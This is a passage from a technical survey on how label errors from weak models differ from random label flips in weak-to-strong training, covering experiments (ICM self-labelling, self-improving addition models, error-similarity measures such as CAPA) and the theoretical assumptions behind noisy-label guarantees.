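*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* reports that, for text, deliberate flips between similar classes did more harm than symmetric flips. This suggests that confusion between similar classes is not the whole reason for the CIFAR-100 result. The experiment compared two sets of flipped labels for 2,818 questions labelled by topic. In one set, each flip changed a question's label to the topic that models most often confused with the correct one, so questions about logging in were labelled as questions about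 passwords. The other set used symmetric flips.

| Flips | Change in accuracy, Laya | Change in accuracy, word-frequency classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, similar topics | −7.4 points | −10.1 points |
| 20%, symmetric | −3.4 points | −6.9 points |
| 40%, symmetric | −8.7 points | −19.5 points |

For Laya, the language model in the experiment, flipping 20% of labels between similar topics did almost as much harm as flipping 40% symmetrically. Each of Laya's results comes from a single run, but for the simpler classifier, with three runs, flips between similar topics also did more harm than symmetric flips at 20%. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) also describes flips between paired classes on CIFAR-100 as harder than symmetric ones, because the wrong labels look plausible.

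The two kinds of flip affect different distinctions between classes. Suppose there are 100 classes, including maple and oak, and 20% of labels are flipped. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes, so 80% of maples keep their label and about 0.2% are labeled oak. The remaining wrong labels don't affect the distinction between maple and oak, which stays clear. If every mislabeled maple is instead labeled oak, the split is 80 to 20, and the student needs more examples to learn the distinction reliably. But no maple is then labeled as an unrelated class such as bridge.

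Flips between similar classes therefore make fine distinctions harder to learn, while symmetric flips make broad distinctions harder to learn. Broad distinctions are usually easier, and a student can recover them if it has enough data and some protection against memorising. This may be why symmetric flips did less harm than similar-class flips to Laya, but more harm to a plainly trained ResNet50 with few images per class.

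Which examples within each class are mislabeled may also matter. Flips between topics affect easy questions as often as hard ones, while a model's errors should be concentrated on hard pictures. The student would have misclassified some of those pictures even after training on correct labels, so a wrong label there does less harm. Gu and colleagues made class-conditional flips that matched the models' confusion rates on CIFAR-10, but they only measured how closely these resembled human labels. Training students on such flips would show how much of the effect comes from which classes the models confuse.

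CIFAR-100 is also both harder than Cats vs Dogs and has more classes, so the paired comparison can't show which difference is responsible for the reversal. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues built three tasks from CIFAR-100, each with 20 classes and the same amount of data. With correct labels, students scored 79.9%, 65.2% and 55.4%. Model errors reduced accuracy the most on the easiest task, even though the number of classes was the same. The researchers did not test random flips on these tasks.

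### A student that also has correct labels

*Strength from Weakness* reported in 2020 that labels made by a weak model helped more than randomly corrupted ones on CIFAR-10. The student also had a small set of correct labels, so it could correct some of the weak model's systematic errors. The researchers first trained a network to learn features from many weakly labelled images, then froze those features and used them to train a classifier on the correctly labelled images.

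They measured how fast the error fell as the number $n$ of correct labels grew. If the error is proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$, a larger $\gamma$ means faster improvement. The number of weak labels grew in proportion to $n^2$, so ten times as many correct labels came with a hundred times as many weak ones.

| Labels available | Exponent $\gamma$ | Error divided by, for ten times as many correct labels |
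|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 0.45–0.46 | about 2.8 |
| Correct labels and random noise | 0.81 | 6.5 |
| Correct labels and a model's predictions | 0.97 | 9.3 |

As the first section explained, about 9% of the random set's labels were wrong, compared with 10% of the model's. This difference favoured random noise, so it can't explain why the error fell faster with the model's predictions. The exponents describe how quickly the error falls, not which student had the lower error at a given size.

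The student can learn features from the weak labels and use the correct labels to name the classes. Even if a weak model calls every pony a horse, a few correct labels are enough to fix the names, as long as training on the weak labels still produces features that separate ponies from horses. In the usual weak-to-strong test, the student gets no correct labels, so the result is little evidence of how many errors it would inherit.

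### How simulated errors compare with human ones

In Gu and colleagues' check against human labels, reported in the first section, model-made labels were closer to the human ones than symmetric flips were. Matching the models' confusion rates achieved about 41% of that improvement at the low noise level, 44% at the medium level and 47% at the high level. The rest depends on which images within a class get the wrong labels, which a confusion matrix doesn't record.

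The distances also put an upper limit on how many simulated errors can match human ones, meaning that they fall on the same image and give the same wrong class. At the low noise level, 13% of the labels in each set were wrong, so the distance would be at most 0.26 if no errors matched. Matching errors lower this maximum by at least twice their share of the labels. Model-made labels had a measured distance of 0.180, so at most 31% of their errors can match human ones. The limit is 25% for class-conditional flips and 20% for symmetric ones. Even the best of the three simulations therefore failed to reproduce most of the human errors.

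*Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) describes two common alternatives for simulating instance-dependent noise. One multiplies an input's features by random vectors to decide which wrong label the input is likely to get. The other trains a network on correct labels and uses its outputs for all or some of the examples.

With random vectors, similar inputs get similar errors, but there is no reason to expect these to resemble the mistakes of a person or a model. A trained network gives more plausible errors. Kim (2023) found in *Pseudo-Label Correction for Instance-Dependent Noise Using Teacher-Student Framework* that most classes of handwritten digits had one main wrong label, with fours usually becoming nines. However, Kim's network had trained on the whole correctly labelled dataset. Dawson and Polikar's simulated labellers instead work on images they did not train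 on, as in the weak-to-strong recipe.

Some noise called instance-dependent is close to random flipping. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, draw a flip rate $q_i$ for each image from a bell curve around the chosen error rate. A network's predictions then determine which wrong class the image gets:

$$P(\tilde{y}_i = k \mid x_i) = \begin{cases} 1-q_i & \text{if } k = y_i \\ q_i\,\pi_k(x_i) & \text{if } k \neq y_i \end{cases}$$

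Here $\pi_k(x_i)$ is the network's probability for class $k$ after removing the correct class and rescaling the others. The input affects the choice of wrong class, but $q_i$ does not depend on how hard the image is. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the procedure amounts to symmetric noise.

*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) uses Ma and colleagues' algorithm and attributes its results to label flips being concentrated on ambiguous images, where a student can partly learn them as a pattern. This explanation would fit a real weak model's errors, but the algorithm as Ma and colleagues describe it does not flip labels more often on ambiguous images.

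### Newer tests

Both paired image experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Their students were networks with tens of millions of parameters, and a search up to October 2026 found no repetition of Gu and colleagues' full comparison with current models. The closest recent study is the 2026 medical-image comparison by Xu and colleagues. The only exception to the advantage of random flips in that study was a set of chest X-rays with 15 classes, which fits the pattern but is only one case.

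In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced label errors by blurring images, lowering their contrast or adding noise, then having a group of models label the damaged versions. With its fur and snout obscured, a dog can look like a black cat. The method can also be limited to images that every model classified correctly beforehand, so that any error must come from the damage. On CIFAR-10, some of these label sets were closer to human uncertainty than an earlier simulated benchmark.

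Islam and colleagues also found that Co-Teaching and another method, DivideMix, could fail on this noise in ways they did not when imperfect raters made errors at comparable rates. Two sets of model-made labels can therefore also differ in difficulty even when their error rates are similar.

*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared Llama-3-70b's labels for relations between words with synthetic noisy labels at a similar error rate, and found the kind of errors that Gu and colleagues describe for many-class tasks. Llama's accuracy varied more from class to class than the synthetic labels' accuracy did, and its wrong labels reflected relationships between the classes.

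Such errors can still do a lot of harm. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), a classifier for online shopping products scored 66.05% after training on labels from a language model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 96.26% after training on correct labels. Across the study's tasks, classifiers trained on language models' labels also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew, which would be expected if they had learned systematic errors. The experiment had no matched set of random label flips, so it does not show whether random flips would have done less harm.

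*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides a dataset, TRIVIA+, that would allow a closer comparison on a language task. The dataset is for training detectors that check whether a given text supports a model's answer. Besides correct labels, it contains labels from a language model acting as judge, two sets with errors taken from human annotators, and one set with random flips. The human-error and random-flip sets each have 15% label noise. A researcher could train the same student on each of these three sets and, after matching the error rate, on the language model's labels.

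## Whose mistakes they are

A wrong label that repeats a mistake the student would have made anyway does little harm, but it can't correct that mistake either. Two experiments from 2025 compared a model's own labels with randomly corrupted labels of about the same accuracy. The model's own labels worked better for true-or-false judgments about text and worse for long addition. Neither experiment had a separate weak supervisor, so the errors in the model's own labels were the student's mistakes.

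### Self-made labels in a prompt

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained language models label datasets without outside help. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that fit together. It gives a set of labelled examples $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other examples in } D\big) - I(D)$$

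The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true". The weight $\alpha$ was between 20 and 50. The search starts from about eight random labels, adds one label at a time and can revise earlier ones.

The researchers used three tasks: judging claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), and judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths task and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The reference labels are the correct answers for TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and one person's judgment per example for Alpaca.

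| Task | Reference labels | The model's own ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

Wen and colleagues tested whether pretrained models simply tolerate wrong labels on these tasks. They made a second set of labels with random errors and the same accuracy as the ICM labels, then used both sets in many-shot prompting, which puts as many labelled examples into the prompt as will fit (160 for Alpaca) and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The ICM labels always gave substantially better results. The researchers show these results in a chart and don't state the error rates or the size of the gap in the text. They suspect that the ICM labels worked better because they agree more closely with the model's own understanding of a correct label.

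Random flips also break the logical rules that ICM enforces. If a prompt contains the same two replies in both orders, and the experimenter flips each label with probability 0.2, the two labels contradict each other 32% of the time. These contradictions could make the task harder to recognise, but Wen and colleagues did not test their effect separately.

Later experiments make the result less certain. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that on Alpaca a prompt with a single random label came within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy reached only about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones. Label quality in a prompt therefore matters much more on some tasks than on others.

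They also noticed that the original prompts ended in a stray space. Removing it improved accuracy more for prompts with random labels than for prompts without examples, so part of the advantage of ICM labels could come from the prompt format. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples.

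### Self-made answers in addition

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* reports the opposite result for a small model with 14 million parameters, trained from scratch to add numbers written with the last digit first. The model first trained on correct sums of up to 10 digits, and then, over eight rounds, on its own answers to longer problems, from 11 digits in the first round to 18 in the eighth.

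For the comparison, the researchers took 19-digit problems and replaced each correct answer with a random number of the same length, with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. They fine-tuned the model on these answers together with all its earlier data and tested it on problems of 19 and 20 digits. It still performed well when 80% of the new answers were random. Training on the model's own answers to 19-digit problems gave worse results than training on partly random answers of comparable accuracy, with the same number of examples and training steps. The paper again shows the results in a chart without exact figures. The researchers attribute the difference to biases in the model's own answers.

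Averaging can explain why the model tolerated so many random answers. A random digit is right about one time in ten. With 80% of answers replaced, the correct digit therefore appears at each position in about $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 28\%$ of answers, and each wrong digit appears in about 8%.

The model's own mistakes were systematic. Most of its wrong digits were off by one, and its errors clustered near the end of the answer, where it also tended to leave digits out. If 80% of the training answers lacked a digit near the end, a student that learned the most common pattern would leave it out too.

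In a related experiment, the researchers simulated such errors by changing some of the last three digits by one, removing up to three of them, or both. After five more rounds of self-training, these errors did more harm than random numbers. A pattern of errors can therefore do harm even if the student did not produce it.

The researchers also took models that scored below 98% on 11-digit sums and trained them on between 10,000 and 1,000,000 of their own answers. Using more answers made these models worse, even though the total number of training steps on 11-digit problems stayed the same, with smaller sets repeated more often.

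### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Judgments about text | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama 3.1, 8B or 70B, pretrained | 14M parameters, trained from scratch |
| Possible answers | True or false | Any number |
| Use of the labels in the comparison | Examples in a prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Treatment of earlier labels | The search can revise them | They stay in the training data |
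| Better labels at similar accuracy | The model's own | Random errors |

Prompting may favour self-made labels because the examples mainly need to show which task to do. Fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the labels it is given, including the errors. But on two of the three text tasks, fine-tuning on self-made labels came within 1.1 points of fine-tuning on correct labels. Wen and colleagues compared ICM labels to labels with random errors only in prompts, so the labels with random errors might have done as well or better in fine-tuning.

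Repeated rounds are another possible cause. The addition study describes an "error avalanche", in which wrong answers at one length lead to more wrong answers at the next. This can't fully explain the result of the comparison, because the model had gone through the same eight rounds whichever 19-digit answers it then received. The new self-made answers may have reinforced mistakes from those rounds, while random answers did not. This is conjecture, but the model did become less accurate on its own mislabelled training problems over further rounds.

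Shrivastava and colleagues saw a similar collapse with pretrained models. When they fine-tuned on large training sets and generated new labels between training steps, the accuracy of some methods fell to about 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Using a single fixed set of labels avoided this. But generating labels in two rounds inside prompts improved results on GSM8K, so repetition is not harmful in itself.

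Another possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that the students differed in how much they could gain from correct labels. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, correct labels were only 1.1 points better than self-made ones, so the errors in the self-made labels did little harm. The addition model could still improve a great deal. In another run, which began with correct sums of up to 16 digits, it learned through self-training to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. Wrong answers could therefore prevent it from learning something that it was able to learn.

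If this is right, a model's own labels work well where it can already do the task and badly where it has a misconception about it. Wen and colleagues built an extreme case in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's own idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

Suppose instead that the intended rule agreed with the student's own judgment 70% of the time. Labels made by the student itself would then be 70% accurate and give it no reason to change its judgment. Correct labels with a random 30% flipped would also be 70% accurate, but the intended rule would fit them better than any other, so a student with enough examples could learn it.

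Other methods have similar trouble on harder tests. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried existing and new techniques on three realistic challenges, and none performed reliably well.

### Measuring shared mistakes

A real weak supervisor shares some but not all of the student's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured this overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), starting from error consistency, a measure that other researchers had developed in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people.

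Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies and the models' errors are unrelated, both are right or both are wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

of questions. With $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the observed share, the similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

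A value of 0 means the errors overlap only by chance, and 1 means they fall on exactly the same questions. If the supervisor is 70% accurate on a yes-or-no task and the student is 80% accurate before training on the weak labels, chance agreement is $0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62$.

| Questions both get wrong | Agreement | Similarity $\kappa$ | Supervisor's accuracy on the student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
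| 0% | 50% | −0.32 | 100% |
| 6% | 62% | 0 | 70% |
| 12% | 74% | 0.32 | 40% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.74 | 0% |

The supervisor is 70% accurate in every row, but what the student can learn from it varies greatly. In the last row, the supervisor's label matches the student's answer whenever the student is wrong.

Goel and colleagues changed the measure in two ways and called the result CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. On questions with several options, two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. CAPA also uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. If one model gives "yes" 49% and another gives it 51%, their top answers differ although the models are almost identical. The observed agreement is now the average over all questions $x$ of

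$$\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\, p_2(o \mid x)$$

where $o$ runs over the answer options. The expected agreement replaces each accuracy with the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. It assumes that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong options. For hard answers to yes-or-no questions, CAPA equals error consistency.

### Similarity and the student's gain

Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion and tested all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. They measured similarity before training the student on weak labels with the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while their supervisors averaged 79.2%. The strong ceiling was 86.3%, so these averages give a PGR of 0.46.

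Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their supervisor's. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's improvement was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, but stayed statistically significant. Squaring these values shows that similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in improvement on its own, but only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

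Some of the correlation may come from how the student starts out. A student that assigns 50% each to "yes" and "no" on every question has a CAPA of exactly 0 with any supervisor, and it has a lot to gain from almost any training. Controlling for accuracy removes some of this effect but perhaps not all. Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

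They also found that, after training, the student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling model got right. It correctly answered 42.2% of those that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The researchers attribute the successes in this second group to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Chance probably contributed too, since two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes.

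If a student could keep every answer that either the supervisor or the ceiling model got right, it would score 89.2%. The ceiling model's score is therefore not a strict upper limit when the supervisor correctly answers questions that the ceiling model gets wrong.

### Random flips and models of the same family

Random flips are independent of every student's mistakes. If labels are flipped with probability $\eta$, a student with accuracy $s$ agrees with them as often as chance predicts for accuracies of $s$ and $1-\eta$, so $\kappa$ is zero on average for every student. In the table above, random flips correspond to the row with 6% shared errors, where 70% of the labels on the student's mistakes are correct. $\kappa$ can fall below zero only if the wrong labels overlap with the student's mistakes less than chance predicts.

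Label errors can be harmful even when their similarity to the student's mistakes is zero. Suppose a student's mistakes are unrelated to question length. Wrong labels on the longest questions then have a $\kappa$ of about zero, but the student can easily learn the pattern. Random flips are also unrelated to the student's current mistakes, but they cannot be predicted from the input.

Which errors the student inherits also matters when it learns from several supervisors. Li and Cai prove that weighting the supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by the student's error above the unavoidable minimum.

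A smaller model from the student's own family is likely to share many of the student's mistakes, because developers usually train both on similar data with similar methods. A judge that shares a model's misconceptions will tend to accept that model's wrong answers. Goel and colleagues give an example from a test in which models judged each other's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

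Nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). The test measured only judging, but in training, the same shared mistakes would reduce what a student can learn from a supervisor's labels.

Closely related models still differ in some of their errors. In *Self-Improving Transformers*, five models with the same design but different random seeds averaged 31% accuracy when multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers. When at least four of them agreed on an answer, it was correct 93.3% of the time, so the models seldom made the same mistake. Models with more training in common may differ less.

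In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family as both supervisors and students. They therefore compared errors that the student probably shared in part with random flips, which were unrelated to the student's own errors. EleutherAI used a Qwen model to supervise a Llama model, which may have reduced the overlap. However, Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two benchmarks and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They compared models of similar ability, so the result does not show whether a weak supervisor's errors also become more like those of a much stronger student as models improve.

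## What weak-to-strong theory assumes about errors

Proving that a student will outperform its labels requires an assumption about the errors, the student or the data. If 30% of the labels are wrong and the errors could be anywhere, many sets of correct answers fit the labels, and the student cannot identify the right one. Theorists have used six main assumptions to narrow the possibilities. Random label flips satisfy most of these assumptions by construction, but a weak model's errors violate several.

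### The errors depend only on the true class

Most theory of noisy labels assumes that the input gives no further information about the label to someone who already knows the true class:

$$P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i,\,x) = P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i)$$

The corrected loss from Natarajan and colleagues cancels the noise on average, but it requires the probability of a flipped label to depend only on the true label. Symmetric and class-conditional flips both meet this condition. The word-counting model from the first section does not, because it mislabels "Not bad at all" but correctly labels "I loved the cast", and both reviews are positive.

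Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to noise models in general. In these models, each example starts with a correct label, which an outside process then corrupts at random. But a weaker model or a simple rule computes each label from the input and gets some inputs wrong. Lang and colleagues conclude that class-conditional noise cannot describe such labels. They also doubt that instance-dependent noise is a suitable description, because the probability of an error at each input is either 0 or 1.

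Labels that do not come from a model can also break the assumption. Clothing1M contains about a million pictures of clothes from online shops, with labels based on the sellers' text. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) ran a statistical test on this dataset and rejected the hypothesis that its label noise depends only on the class.

Such a test can use an upper limit on how predictable the labels are. If the noise depends only on the class, the best guess at the label of a picture from class $i$ is the most common label in row $i$ of the transition matrix $T$. No predictor can then match more than a share

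$$\sum_i P(y=i)\,\max_j T_{ij}$$

of held-out labels, except by chance. For symmetric flips, this is the share of correct labels. If a trained network predicts clearly more labels than the limit allows, the errors must depend on the pictures.

Students often exceed this kind of limit when a weak model supplies the labels, as Burns and colleagues' agreement figures showed. The Clothing1M result is evidence about real label noise in general, not weak models in particular, because its labels come from shops.

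### Can a fixed model's errors be random?

One reply to Lang and colleagues is that a fixed model's errors can still be random for the student. The student does not learn from the input $x$ directly but from its own features $\varphi(x)$, and many inputs may have nearly the same features. The relevant error probability is then

$$P(\tilde{y} \neq y \mid \varphi(x))$$

which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

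Suppose a weak model errs whenever it splits a rare word badly, and this happens in 30% of reviews of every kind. For a student with no feature for word splitting, these errors are like symmetric flips, because 70% of the labels are correct for every kind of review. A student with that feature can predict the errors, so whether an error counts as noise depends on the student as well as the weak model.

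The results of Lang and colleagues cover an older method, co-training, as a special case. In co-training, two models see different parts of each input, and theorists assume that the parts are independent given the true class. Under this assumption, if the supervisor reads only a review's headline and the student reads only its text, the supervisor's errors are exactly class-conditional noise for the student. The assumption rarely holds in practice. For example, a reviewer who is sarcastic in the headline is likely to be sarcastic in the text too.

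Randomness can also come from the supervisor's training. The supervisor could have trained on different samples, and each input has some probability of error across them. When we average over training runs, the variance from the earlier analysis becomes noise, but bias, such as the misreading of "not bad", remains.

### The correct label is the most likely one

The averaging argument does not need every input to have the same flip rate. It needs the correct label to be more likely than any other at each input:

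$$P(\tilde{y}=y \mid x) > P(\tilde{y}=k \mid x) \quad \text{for every } k \neq y$$

The theorem of Priebe and colleagues covers symmetric noise, which satisfies the condition up to the flip-rate limit given earlier.

With limited data, it also matters how many inputs have an error probability close to one half. Tsybakov noise, a standard model in learning theory, limits their share. If $\eta(x)$ is the error probability at $x$ in a two-class task, it requires that

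$$P\big(\eta(x) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} - t\big) \le C\,t^{\kappa}$$

for small $t$ and some positive constants $C$ and $\kappa$.

In the earlier example of cut-offs on a score between 0 and 1, many weak models could have cut-offs spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, with each input labeled by one of them at random. The error probability is then within $t$ of one half for a share $0.8t$ of the inputs, so the condition holds with $C = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 1$. A single weak model with a cut-off of 0.6 violates the condition because the error probability is 1 at every score between 0.5 and 0.6.

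Any fixed weak model that makes mistakes violates the assumption in the same way. This follows without an experiment, because the correct label has probability 0 wherever the model is wrong. Averaging over training runs, or over inputs that look alike to the student, makes the assumption hold only where the majority of the labels are correct.

### Errors on different examples are independent

For labels to average out, the errors on different examples must be independent:

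$$P(\tilde{y}_1,\dots,\tilde{y}_n \mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i,y_i)$$

Angluin and Laird's guarantee for random flips uses this. If an experimenter flips each label separately, it holds exactly.

Whether a weak model's labelled examples are independent depends on what is treated as random. They are independent if the supervisor is fixed and the inputs are drawn at random. Charikar and colleagues use this independence to extend their guarantee from unlimited data to a finite sample of $n$ labelled examples. The extra error in their bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. But more labels bring the student closer to the best fit to the supervisor's predictions, including the wrong ones, so they don't necessarily bring it closer to the correct answers.

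If the supervisor's training is also random, the errors are no longer independent, because one training run affects all the labels. Suppose the errors on any two of $n$ similar inputs have correlation $\rho$. The average error then varies as much as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With 1,000 labels and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about 9.9, and with unlimited labels it is 10. A student that sees a million such labels would therefore still have the protection of only ten independent ones.

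*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) compares independent errors with systematic ones. In its linear model, a "noisy" supervisor gives the correct numerical answer plus independent noise, while a "biased" one uses the wrong weights. The student trains on the supervisor's answers with a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps it close to its pretrained state. With a noisy supervisor and no penalty, the student's errors average to zero, though it needs more labels than it would if the labels were correct.

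With a biased supervisor, more data does not solve the problem. Let $b_w^2$ be the supervisor's squared bias and $b_s^2$ that of the pretrained student. Leaving out a third term that can only add to the error, their bound says that the student's expected squared error is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 b_w^2 + \left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 b_s^2$$

If both squared biases are 1, this is 1 without a penalty and 0.5 at the best penalty, $\lambda = 1$. The student's answer lies between two wrong answers whose errors do not cancel.

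Somerstep and colleagues illustrate the problem by having Falcon-7B, a small language model, teach GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. Falcon's answers had the right style but contained factual errors, such as naming the wrong actor for a film role. After training on such answers, GPT-3.5 was asked for words that rhyme with "instruct" and replied in pirate language without giving any. The original GPT-3.5 could easily answer the same request. This is only one example, but it shows a student picking up its supervisor's weakness along with the intended style.

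### Several supervisors err independently

With $m$ supervisors, theorists often assume that the errors of one are unrelated to the errors of another within each true class:

$$P(\tilde{y}^{(1)},\dots,\tilde{y}^{(m)} \mid y) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(\tilde{y}^{(j)} \mid y)$$

Dawid and Skene introduced this model in 1979 to combine several clinicians' assessments of the same patients. Data programming applies similar ideas to simple labelling rules, such as "positive if the review contains 'incredible'", and combines the rules' outputs into one label per example.

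The assumption is useful because it lets an experimenter estimate each supervisor's accuracy without any correct labels. Take two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, and supervisors that are equally accurate on both. If $a_j$ is twice the accuracy of supervisor $j$ minus 1, the average product of two supervisors' labels is $M_{jk} = a_j a_k$. With three supervisors,

$$a_1^2 = \frac{M_{12}\,M_{13}}{M_{23}}$$

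For accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, the average products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The formula gives $a_1 = 0.6$ and recovers the accuracy of 80%.

Shared mistakes can make this estimate badly wrong. Suppose three supervisors are each 70% accurate, but two of them are copies of the same model. The copies always agree, so $M_{12} = 1$, while $M_{13}$ and $M_{23}$ are 0.16. The formula then gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the third supervisor 58%. It overestimates the copies' accuracy because they make the same errors, and it treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

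Separate sets of random label flips satisfy the assumption. Goel and colleagues' comparison of 130 language models suggests that real models' errors usually violate it, since the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Lang and colleagues point out that combining supervisors well would not explain why a student outperforms the combined label. They cite a benchmark in which most methods for combining rules did little better than a majority vote once the final classifier had been trained. One guarantee for data programming assumes that the correct answer $y$ and the input $x$ are independent given the combined label $\tilde{y}$. The input would then contain no information about the correct answer beyond that label, so there would be nothing to gain by training a student.

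Another guarantee, by Fu and colleagues, is too weak to show any improvement. Lang and colleagues work it out for two equally common classes, with rules that label a share $P(S)$ of the inputs, err on a share $\alpha$ of those and abstain on the rest. The bound on the student's error becomes

$$P(S)\cdot 4\alpha(1-\alpha) + 1 - P(S)$$

If the rules label everything and err 10% of the time, the bound is 36%. If they label only half the inputs, it is 68%, which is worse than guessing. Such a bound is correct, but a student can satisfy it whether it corrects its labels or makes them worse.

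### The student cannot represent the errors, or learns from a convex set

Some theorems restrict the student instead of the errors. The simplest restriction is that no function the student can represent reproduces the supervisor's mistakes. Random label flips satisfy this condition on new inputs because no function of the input predicts them.

The same errors can be easy for one student to copy and hard for another. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that gives each word a weight can copy the rule exactly by using only those two words. It then repeats every mistake the rule makes and can only guess on reviews that contain neither word. For a student whose features capture more of a text's meaning, the rule may be harder to learn than the actual sentiment.

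The theorem of Charikar and colleagues instead uses a student that chooses from a convex set containing the correct answer. If $g$ is the supervisor's function, $f^*$ the correct one and $\mathcal{F}$ the student's set, the assumptions are

$$f^* \in \mathcal{F}, \quad \mathcal{F} \text{ convex}, \quad \hat{f} = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} E\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2$$

They place no restriction on $g$, so the supervisor's mistakes can follow any pattern. But the guaranteed gain is only the misfit, which is zero if the student can copy its supervisor.

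Convexity holds when an experimenter trains only a model's final linear layer, but it generally fails when all the weights change, as in ordinary fine-tuning. It is also unclear whether a real student can represent the correct answer, since strong ceilings are usually below 100%. Limited data may explain part of that shortfall.

Charikar and colleagues also allow for a student that can only come within a mean squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the correct answer, which adds a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to the bound. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the square root is 0.1, so even a small shortfall can outweigh the guaranteed gain.

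Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound for classification that assumes nothing about where the supervisor errs. Let $F^*$, $F_w$ and $F_s$ be the class probabilities given by the correct answer, the supervisor and the student. Let $d$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Then, for some constant $C$,

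$$\big|\,d(F^*,F_s) - d(F^*,F_w)\,\big| \le C\sqrt{d(F_w,F_s)}$$

A student that stays close to its supervisor cannot be much better or much worse than it. Yao and colleagues note that the student must disagree with its supervisor to improve on it, but training reduces that disagreement.

In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models trained to recognise harmless answers, students did better with stronger supervisors, as the bound would suggest. But the bound allows equally for improvement and decline, so it cannot explain why random flips and weak-model errors lead to different results at the same accuracy. It also requires every class probability to be above zero, which excludes the hard labels used in a matched comparison.

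### Gaussian features and labels close to guessing

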